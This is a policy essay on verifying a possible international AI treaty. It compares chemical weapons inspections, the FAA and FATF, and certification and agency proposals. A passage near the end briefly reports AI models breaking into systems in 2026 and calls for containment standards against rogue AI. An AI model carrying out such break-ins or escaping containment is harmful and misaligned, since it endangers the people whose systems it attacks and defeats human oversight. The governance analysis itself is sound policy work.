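The United States Senate agreed to the convention in April 1997 with 28 conditions, and Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998. The act gives OPCW inspectors a right to enter American plants but limits it in three ways.

Inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. For a routine inspection, the government can obtain an administrative warrant by showing that the convention covers the site and that the OPCW selected it by the proper procedure. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, which a judge can issue only if sworn evidence shows probable cause to search that particular place.

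The president may also refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The act does not require the president to convince a court or the OPCW that the threat is real.

Under the third limit, samples may not leave the United States for analysis. When Ukraine asked for help, the Director-General chose two laboratories to test the samples independently of each other. For an American sample, the Director-General could choose only laboratories in the United States, and a government that had accused Washington of cheating might not believe their results.

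The warrant rule has a basis in the convention, which requires a state to allow the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches. The president's veto is much harder to defend. The convention lets a state protect national security through managed access, but it also requires that each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. Refusing one altogether would be legal under domestic law but very probably a breach of international law under the Vienna Convention.

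American courts can narrow a treaty's domestic reach too. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act, whose words covered almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond. Six held that Congress had not made clear that it meant to turn an ordinary local assault into a federal chemical weapons crime. The other three thought that the act did cover Bond's conduct but that Congress had no power to reach it.

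The majority did not overturn a 1920 precedent that lets Congress pass laws to carry out a treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power. AI rules would depend less on that precedent, because frontier developers sell across state lines and Congress can regulate them under its ordinary power over interstate commerce. But the case shows why an AI statute should be worded precisely. Judges might well read a vague ban on "dangerous AI development" narrowly, whereas a duty to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations would leave them little to interpret.

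### Inspecting an American data centre

If an AI treaty came into force in the United States with an implementing act modelled on the 1998 chemical weapons act, inspectors could visit a declared data centre fairly easily. If the operator refused, the government would show a judge that the site exceeded the treaty's threshold and that the inspectorate had picked it by a neutral method.

An undeclared data centre would be harder to inspect. The government would need sworn evidence that the building probably hid a violation, and a foreign rival's classified intelligence might never reach the judge in usable form. Electricity records, chip sales and satellite images of cooling equipment could serve as evidence instead. Congress could not abolish the warrant requirement, because the Constitution overrides both statutes and treaties. Courts allow warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated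 industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to add more.

For AI, a ban on exporting samples would probably become a ban on exporting data. The inspectors' evidence would be activity logs, network records and perhaps fragments of a model, and an American company would fight to keep all of it on site. Inspectors would have to analyse it there or in an American laboratory, with equipment that both the host and the inspectorate trusted.

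The convention's inspection timetable would also be far too slow for AI. Chemical residue can survive a hurried clean-up, but an operator can stop a training run and delete its logs within minutes. Watching the vehicles leaving the site would help little, since the operator can send a model out over a network. The convention's managed access rules explicitly allow the host to cover computers and log them off. That is sensible in a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental, but in a data centre it would hide what the inspectors came to see.

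An AI treaty would therefore need evidence that exists before anyone asks for an inspection, such as continuous, sealed logs that the operator cannot alter. Operators could agree to the recording in advance, perhaps as a condition of buying controlled chips, which would reduce the need for a warrant. A court might still have to decide how much such a condition can require.

The president's veto over inspections is the greatest danger to such a treaty. The leading American developers have military customers, so a president could claim a national security interest in almost any large data centre. China would surely reserve the same right, and each side could then keep inspectors out of the sites the other most wanted to see. Negotiators would be wise to agree on the text of the main implementing laws along with the treaty, before either side ratifies it. The proposed superintelligence agreement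 would face the same limits in the United States.

### National laws without inspectors

Two other arrangements oblige states to legislate but give nobody a comparable right to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires each member to take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons within its territory or under its control, in the text reproduced by the University of Oregon. The convention has no inspectorate and no routine declarations that outsiders verify. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a very large secret biological weapons programme.

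Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put American biotechnology companies' secrets at risk. Both objections also come up in the debate on inspecting AI laboratories. Members set up a new working group in 2022, and compliance and verification were still among its topics when it met in August 2026, according to CBW Events (2026). GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that the group has made more progress on helping the victims of an attack, provisionally adopting draft recommendations this year.

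In 2004 the United Nations Security Council took a quicker route with Resolution 1540, which orders every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Members must also control related materials and exports. Because the Council acted under its binding powers, the duty applied even to countries that had never joined the weapons treaties. A committee collects national reports, compares them with a list of required measures and connects countries that need help to those that offer it. It has no inspectors to send to check whether a law works in practice.

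A resolution of this kind could oblige every country to have a basic AI reporting law without waiting for nearly 200 ratifications. The United States and China could each veto it, but they might well agree to a text aimed at companies and criminals, as they did in 2004, because it would not cover their government laboratories. The resolution would help close off places where developers could escape regulation, but it would do little to reassure the two countries about each other.

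### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and gave up its declared stockpile. OPCW experts soon found the declaration inconsistent, and from 2014 they reported unresolved questions about it, which eventually numbered 26. Other OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons.

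The penalties were weak. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Assad. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights and some other privileges in April 2021, but Assad's government still did not correct its declaration. Assad's fall in the civil war in December 2024 finally opened the sites. The inspectors had been right for a decade but could not make the government tell the truth, and an AI inspectorate that caught a great power hiding chips could have the same problem.

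The new government has cooperated, and the scale of the deception is now much clearer. More than 100 sites besides the 26 may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared weapons. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

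Even so, evidence has disappeared. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but poor security delayed its inspectors' visit until January 2026. When they arrived, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

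The members restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although their 2021 decision had required the Director-General to confirm first that Syria had completed every measure demanded of it. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, notes that 19 of the 26 questions were still open at the time (SNHR). Applying the old decision strictly would have punished the new government for Assad's lies, but the exception also gives future violators reason to think that the conditions for getting their rights back are negotiable.

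## A proposal to certify countries and leave companies to national regulators

International chemical inspectors visit plants that national authorities already supervise. An international AI body could instead examine the national regulators and leave companies to them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach jurisdictional certification and proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries that meet a common standard. Certified countries would not import AI products from uncertified countries or export chips to them. Aviation, shipping and finance already work roughly this way, so their record can help in judging the proposal.

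### Three licences

The common standard could take many forms. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country has to license three things:

- **Models that take more than about 10²⁴ operations to train.** Before training starts, the developer tells the national regulator about its methods, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The regulator also controls access to the finished model.
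- **Firms that train models above a certain amount of compute.** A firm has to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed earlier rules.
- **Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.** The operator accounts for every chip it buys, protects customers' models from theft and reports customers who train frontier models. It may not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

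The licences reinforce one another, since a developer without the first licence would struggle to find a large data centre willing to do the work. But the example thresholds leave a gap. A data centre with 900 H100 chips would need no licence, yet it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 32 days. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might do better to measure a data centre's total computing speed and consider how closely neighbouring sites are connected, so that nobody can avoid the licensing rules by splitting a run among small sites.

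None of the large AI jurisdictions would qualify under this version today, because neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train a model, and China's filing system covers only services offered to the public. However, the proposal lets countries use other legal mechanisms if the organization agrees that they meet the standard.

### Laws on the books and the capacity to enforce them

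The certifier would check whether a country has written the international standard into its law and whether it can reliably enforce that law. The certifier could do the first check mostly by reading statutes. A country with three inspectors for 50 data centres should fail the enforcement check, even if its excellent licensing law passes the first.

Judging a regulator's capacity takes evidence about results, such as how many licences it has refused and what it did when a company broke the rules. Most of that evidence would come from the regulator itself. As an independent check, the organization could also track who owns AI chips and where they are. Trager and colleagues treat this tracking as optional, but it should be compulsory. If a regulator reported 40 large data centres and the chip records pointed to 55, the organization would know to ask about the discrepancy.

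### How trade would enforce the standard

The organization could not fine anyone. Enforcement would come from the domestic laws of certified countries, in roughly this order:

1. The organization finds that a country falls short and refuses or withdraws its certificate.
2. Certified countries ban imports of products if any AI in the supply chain comes from that country.
3. They also stop exporting AI chips and other sensitive inputs to it.
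4. The country changes its laws or strengthens its regulator, passes a new assessment and regains access.

States are usually reluctant to carry out steps like the second and third. A state that punishes a violator loses trade, while all states share the benefit, so each would rather leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with the violator would lose its own certificate.

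Some invented figures show why this could work and how it could fail. Suppose a medium-sized country's AI trade is worth $100 billion a year: $60 billion with the largest market, $30 billion with other certified countries and $10 billion with an uncertified one.

| | Trade it keeps if it enforces the bans | Trade it keeps if it refuses and loses its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The largest market is certified | $90 billion | $10 billion |
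| The largest market has left | $30 billion | $70 billion |

In the first case, a country loses far less by punishing the violator than by refusing to, so doing it takes little courage. In the second, the rules oblige the country to cut off its best customer, so it will probably leave too. If it does, the next country has even less certified trade to protect. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They expect that a key state's exit could set off further exits, which could destroy the regime or leave a weaker version in which each country chooses whether to enforce the rules.

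It would therefore matter a great deal which countries founded the organization. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the organization and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. If the United States or China stayed out, the founders would have to begin by refusing the products of one of the two leading AI countries.

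The evidence that trade penalties strengthen treaties is encouraging but indirect. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But the comparison was with treaties that had mostly failed. States may also accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

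The export ban would be much easier to apply than the import ban because chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. A customs officer who examines an imported car cannot tell whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design the brakes, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than goods and expect export controls to evolve. An import ban limited to AI services sold directly to customers would be less ambitious, but governments could enforce it.

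### Would the bans be legal?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between trading partners but make exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the proposed bans would probably fit these exceptions. A WTO panel might apply a necessity test, weighing how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

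A common international standard would help the legal case for the bans, because WTO rules on technical barriers favour such standards over purely national ones. But the case depends on the bans being effective, and the import ban is weakest on this point. A government would find it hard to argue that blocking a foreign chatbot contributes much to safety while its citizens freely download the same model. The certifier would also have to treat similar laws alike. If it approved an ally's weak regulator and rejected a rival's equally weak one, the ban would look like protectionism.

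### Monitoring as a service for small countries

Many countries could not build a regulator able to examine frontier models. Under the proposal, such a country could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its territory. The organization's staff would do the technical checks, and the national government would impose any penalties. The country would save the cost of creating an agency and retraining it whenever standards changed. It would also not have to store sensitive company data on government computers it could not protect.

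This is a voluntary form of substitution for one task. The government keeps its legal power over the company and has to use it. If the organization reported an unlicensed training run and the government did nothing, the country would not be in full compliance.

Money laundering controls show how badly poor countries can need such help. Assessors gave low effectiveness ratings to 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). The body that runs those assessments responded in October 2026 by agreeing to tailor them for countries with little capacity (The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026). For AI, doing the technical work for a country seems safer than relaxing the test, since developers could move their training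 to countries with the lightest checks.

### Aviation: one standard, two assessors

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for air safety and audits how well governments apply them. Its auditors ask at least 851 questions in eight areas, and a country's score depends on how many answers are satisfactory. Costa Rica's score fell from 89.7 per cent in 2017 to 61.9 per cent in late 2025, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*. Its score for staff licensing fell from 91.3 to 39.2 per cent. ICAO publishes such results but leaves other governments to decide whether to restrict a country's flights.

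The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and puts those that do in Category 1. If a country falls to Category 2, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights as their own. Costa Rica still holds Category 1 despite its poor ICAO score.

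Mexico's experience suggests the penalty works. The FAA downgraded the country in May 2021 and restored Category 1 in September 2023, as Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026) recounts. In between, the Mexican authorities improved aircraft inspections and pilots' medical checks, and the FAA repeatedly sent experts to help (Airways' *FAA Returns Mexico to Highest Safety Category*). The FAA audited Mexico again in August 2026 and made 21 observations on 339 items. Mexico will learn the final result in February 2027, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026).

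The prospect of access to a large market can also lead countries that don't yet have it to seek assessment. Kazakhstan invited American assessors in September 2026 because it needs a Category 1 rating before its airlines can fly directly to the United States (Qazinform's *FAA completes five-day aviation safety assessment in Kazakhstan* (2026)).

India's case is more awkward for the IAIO. ICAO raised two significant safety concerns there in December 2012 and accepted India's corrections in August 2013. The FAA downgraded India anyway in January 2014 after its own audit, as ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) reports. The main reason was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India recovered its rating in April 2015 and is waiting for the result of another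 FAA audit, which ended on 20 November 2026.

The FAA may well have been right about the inspectors, but its assessment mattered more to Indian airlines than the international one did. The same could happen with AI. Trager and colleagues allow leading states to run separate assessments, partly because those states may know things about AI that they will not share. If the United States and China each ran their own, companies would care about those two national ratings, and the IAIO's certificate might become a formality.

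Aviation also had an easier start, because every government wants foreign aircraft to arrive safely and officials can stop an aircraft when it lands. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft and engines also improved greatly in that time, so the figures can't show how much the audits contributed.

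### Money laundering: grades and lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989, sets 40 recommendations for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) describes the two tests that reviewers from other member countries apply. For technical compliance, they check whether a country has the laws, institutions and powers each recommendation requires. For effectiveness, they rate 11 practical outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. Canada's September 2026 report rated six outcomes substantial and five moderate. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to judge AI regulators in a similar way.

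FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to a plan and timetable for fixing those weaknesses. It had 22 entries in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In October FATF removed four and added none, leaving 18. The "blacklist" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar (National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026)).

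A FATF listing does not create legal duties for American banks, which come from US law, but banks still respond to it. The FACT Coalition's *FACT Sheets*, from an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, describes banks as unofficial enforcers because they adjust their risk practices to FATF's findings. Insurers, investors and large customers might help an AI certifier in a similar way, by avoiding uncertified countries before any government passed a trade ban.

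Supporters of listing could cite Côte d'Ivoire as an example. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024 with a plan to improve supervision, investigations and enforcement. The country strengthened bank supervision, widened access to information on company ownership and increased prosecutions. FATF removed it from the list in October 2026, after assessors checked the reforms on site (allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026)). More broadly, Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

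Countries seem to change their laws and institutions under this pressure. It is much less clear whether criminals launder less money as a result, and Trager and colleagues admit that the trend is inherently hard to measure. Reforms also don't always last. Iraq returned to the grey list in June 2026, eight years after leaving FATF's monitoring (Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*).

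The United States is the best test of whether the method works on a country that others cannot easily punish. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found "serious gaps" in access to information about who really owns American companies. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their owners. FATF then raised the country's rating on this point from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

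The next administration reversed the reform. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and citizens from reporting. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already provided (National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026)).

FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December, after a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). The reviewers rated nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial and found the country had met or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations. They criticised the retreat on ownership, placed the country under enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to correct the main deficiencies (ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026)).

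The reviewers' willingness to criticise a founding member is encouraging for an AI certifier. But the United States had dropped a central reform knowing that an evaluation was coming, and so far the only consequence is a roadmap. Banks can avoid a small country's transactions, but they can hardly avoid the dollar. Certified states would find it similarly hard to avoid dealing with a leading AI country if their own companies relied on its models and chips.

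### Trade secrets and national champions

The strongest argument for leaving companies to national regulators is that it helps protect secrets. Serious safety tests can require access to a model's internals and training methods. If international staff had that access, some might pass the information to rival states or companies. Under certification, national officials would examine the model and tell the international organization only what it needed to know about their work. Trager and colleagues compare these national agencies to a "firewall". IAEA inspectors, by contrast, enter nuclear plants themselves.

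Updating the standards might still reveal some company secrets. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. A run of 10²³ operations could then produce a model that used to need 10²⁴, so the licensing threshold should fall by the same factor. If the company's government explained the reason for the change, it would reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues note that regulators can estimate such gains by comparing models' compute with their test scores, without learning the method. A government could also recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons, though other members would be less likely to accept it.

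The obvious objection is that the leading states would be judging their own companies. A regulator in Washington or Beijing would decide whether to hold back a company that its government might be relying on to beat the other country. The certifier could confirm that the regulator had good laws and enough staff, but it would have little way of knowing whether officials had been lenient with a favoured company.

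Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to lift inspections, saying that a sign that the owner had inspected the lift might not be very credible. Trager and colleagues quote the remark to support outside monitoring for countries that request it, but it applies more strongly to the leading AI states, which they expect to supervise their own firms.

How much this matters depends on the rule. No government wants a chatbot that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, so even a biased regulator has its own reasons to test for that properly. But a government may gain from letting its own company exceed a limit on the size of training runs. FATF's criticism of the United States provides little reassurance about such a limit, because the ownership rules were public and a hidden training run would not be. Certification therefore suits shared safety standards well,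 but a cap on training would also need direct evidence about chips.

### Military AI stays outside

The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies build most frontier models, that governments are already regulating those companies, and that arms control is slow and often fails. They would rather regulate civilian AI now and use that experience in later talks on military AI.

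The paper's definition of civilian AI needs more work. In one place the paper defines it by who builds it, excluding systems made under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Elsewhere it defines it by how people use the technology. If a company built a model for the public and later adapted it for an army, the model would be civilian under the first definition, but its military use would not be under the second. The first definition would also let a government exempt a project by placing it under the defence ministry, a gap that American, Chinese and EU rules share.

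### What the authors wrote later

In a 2025 paper, Harack and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 proposal, class jurisdictional certification as indirect verification because a national regulator stands between the verifier and the activity. They expect states checking others to prefer direct verification, which gives more reliable information, and states under inspection to prefer indirect verification, which lets them protect their secrets. Most governments would be in both positions at once. Harack and colleagues do not choose between the two approaches, and they take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. They also plan for treaties that might cover military and intelligence uses, which the 2023 proposal left out.

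The later work describes a possible way to protect secrets. Two rival states could jointly control a data centre in a neutral country to check each other's models. Both would inspect the testing software beforehand, and the computers would release only a verdict on compliance. If this worked, a state could submit to direct verification without exposing its companies' methods, and the main argument for relying on national regulators would be much weaker. But Harack and colleagues caution that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

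## Proposals for an international agency that audits national AI regulation

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would judge a country's regulator, not individual companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would go further. National regulators would still assess and approve frontier models, but the agency would set common standards, monitor whether countries and companies comply with them, and eventually send its own auditors into data centres.

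### Four steps at home

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, begins with national law because the agency would otherwise have nothing to audit. Each of the four proposed domestic steps starts as a duty to inform the government and could later become a duty to get its approval or pass an inspection.

| Step | At first | Later | Closest current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The developer tells the government before a large training run | The developer argues that the run is safe, and the regulator approves it | EU: notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
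| Security | The developer reports how it protects its models from theft | The state sets strict standards, and its intelligence agencies help | EU: a duty to protect the most advanced models against cyberattack |
| Data centres | Owners report large sites and large jobs for foreign customers | Auditors receive anonymised usage reports and inspect sites | None in American, Chinese or EU AI rules |
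| Release | The developer shares its test results | The regulator decides whether the model may be released | China: officials test public chatbots before accepting a filing |

No country has all four steps, and every country lacks usage reports, the step an international agency would need most. Belfield describes a possible method for these reports. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with an undeclared training run may not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it computes.

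Regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance, so approving training runs would not be entirely new. A developer that refused to take part would lose the right to assemble the huge numbers of chips that frontier training needs.

The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. At the third, a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the highest levels are meant to stop hostile states. Belfield reported that no company had reached the third level as of 2024. An agency that brought foreign auditors into poorly protected data centres would add to the risk of theft, so security should improve before the audits begin.

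### An agency that grows out of safety institutes

The agency would have three tasks, all borrowed from the IAEA: writing standards, monitoring compliance, and spreading the benefits of the technology. The third would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join, since they could receive training and computing power. Belfield expects the agency to develop in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
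2. The institutes share data and methods through an international network.
3. Governments use AI summits to turn those methods into common standards.
4. The agency compares what companies promised with national law and the institutes' findings, and tries out remote monitoring of chips.
5. Its auditors visit the largest data centres.

The visits could be narrow. Auditors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check the monitoring features for tampering, without seeing any model. This is a form of integration, and Belfield treats its difference from jurisdictional certification as a matter of degree.

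Governments can complete the first three phases without a treaty, which is the plan's main attraction. But those phases do not lead naturally to the fourth. Exchanging test methods gives institutes no authority over anyone's data centre, and a government can benefit from the exchange for years without agreeing to be monitored.

### What became of the 2024 expectations

Belfield expected 10²⁶ operations to become the usual trigger for extra scrutiny. California and New York adopted it, but the EU kept 10²⁵. The plan also assumed that American developers would keep reporting large runs to the federal government under an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order at least showed that such reporting was administratively possible, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company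 wanted to deceive.

The first phase, testing by national institutes, has gone best in Britain. The country's AI Security Institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year.

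Other countries are further behind. India announced an institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026, but Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* says India still can't test frontier models itself. An international agency that relied on national institutes would have excellent evidence from a few countries but almost none from many others.

The network of institutes, Belfield's second phase, exists, but its focus has changed. According to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next*, ten countries and the EU agreed to create it in Seoul in May 2024, hoping to make their tests comparable and to share expertise and data. It began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,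 Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

The new name describes a scientific club. Members share knowledge about how to measure AI, which is useful, but the British announcement mentions no common rules that members must adopt and no monitoring of whether they do. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* observed that governments, companies and research organisations increasingly develop their own methods of measuring AI, which makes results hard to compare.

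Part of Belfield's idea was proposed again in October 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI models. About 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act cannot set containment rules for a laboratory that never sells its models in Europe, although the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days before the scientists' call that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

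### Chips as the reward for compliance

Belfield proposes a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, to support the agency. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The proposal is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards.

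The agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip its own identity number. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. Every later sale would add an entry, so the last recorded owner would have to answer for a missing chip. Auditors would check a random sample. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location. Exporters would tie their sales to the agency's findings only in the last phase.

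Suppose a Gulf state wants 50,000 advanced chips for a new data centre. It would have to pass a law on frontier training, set up a regulator and accept the agency's monitoring. Once the agency found it compliant, it could receive the chips. If the regulator later ignored an undeclared training run, the state would keep the chips it had but receive no more. Belfield argues that losing access to new chips would hurt because chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody can stockpile a lasting supply.

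That argument holds for a country that wants to keep up with the leaders, but it is much weaker for a treaty with a fixed limit on training. The 32,000 H100s that can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days will still be able to after better chips go on sale, so exporters would need the right to keep monitoring chips they have already delivered.

The agreement would also have the most power over the countries that matter least to a limit on frontier training. The chip supply chain depends mainly on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would be under pressure, and might resent it as non-nuclear states resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries could hardly deny the United States chips that its own companies design.

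China is already subject to American export controls, and the agreement would at least offer it a way to have them relaxed. Still, Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger at the controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could harmonise safety rules among its members, but it could not inform the American government about the AI systems China was training.

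The allies' hold on the supply chain also may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in important equipment and another that Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs. It also reports a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

### A treaty that would halt dangerous projects

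The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives safety institutes a more powerful role. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed it in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing other proposals made since 2023. They consider American and Chinese membership essential, and would ideally have the treaty cover private and government models, both civilian and military. That scope would include the military laboratories that American, Chinese and EU rules leave out.

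The treaty has a compute threshold but leaves the institutes to choose the figure, revise it and decide how to count operations. Proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed for a large training run, a single H100 would pass 10²¹ operations in about 29 days, while 10²⁵ would take about 3,200 chips running for 90 days. The lower threshold could cover a university laboratory, while the higher one could cover only a well-funded company. Few parliaments would ratify a treaty without knowing which of these it regulated, so the text should at least set a starting figure and a range.

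A developer above the threshold would face several checks:

- Institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve and with access to its internal workings.
- The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below an agreed level.
- Accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and risk management.
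- Cloud companies would verify who their customers are and report how much computing they use.

If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

In their summary, Scholefield and her co-authors give the network of institutes the power to pause, but under their detailed provisions the institutes judge the risk and states are responsible for enforcing the pause. The first arrangement would be substitution and the second integration. Integration is more realistic, but each state would need the legal power to stop a dangerous training run, and the United States lacks that power.

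The provisions also leave open what happens when institutes disagree, for example if the American institute is satisfied with an American model and the Chinese institute is not. The treaty has no voting rule. In practice the American view might prevail because, as the review notes, institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. Other members would then have to accept results they could not repeat. The US government could also keep foreign testers out, as its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed.

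The burden of proof creates the opposite danger. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, wants tests that would plainly convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers show that their models are safe. The treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's approach, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. If every institute had to be convinced, one country's institute could hold up a rival's model by remaining unconvinced.

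Better science would reduce such disputes, but it doesn't exist yet. Nobody can calculate a figure for a frontier model comparable to the American nuclear regulator's goal for reactors, which is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A rival would more readily accept a halt based on clear evidence of danger, such as a demonstration that a model can help someone develop a weapon, than one based on a lack of evidence that the model is safe.

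Scholefield and colleagues say only that it "may be beneficial" for an international institution to carry out the treaty's inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. This is surprisingly cautious, because international inspection is much closer to a necessity for a treaty that needs both the United States and China.

### Why a rival government needs different evidence

A regulator that suspects a developer of under-reporting a training run can ask the cloud company for its billing records. The cloud company is a separate business and risks a penalty for lying, so if its figures match the developer's, the regulator has good reason to believe them. A rival government has much less reason to believe them, because the developer, the cloud company and the regulator all answer to the same state, which may itself be hiding something.

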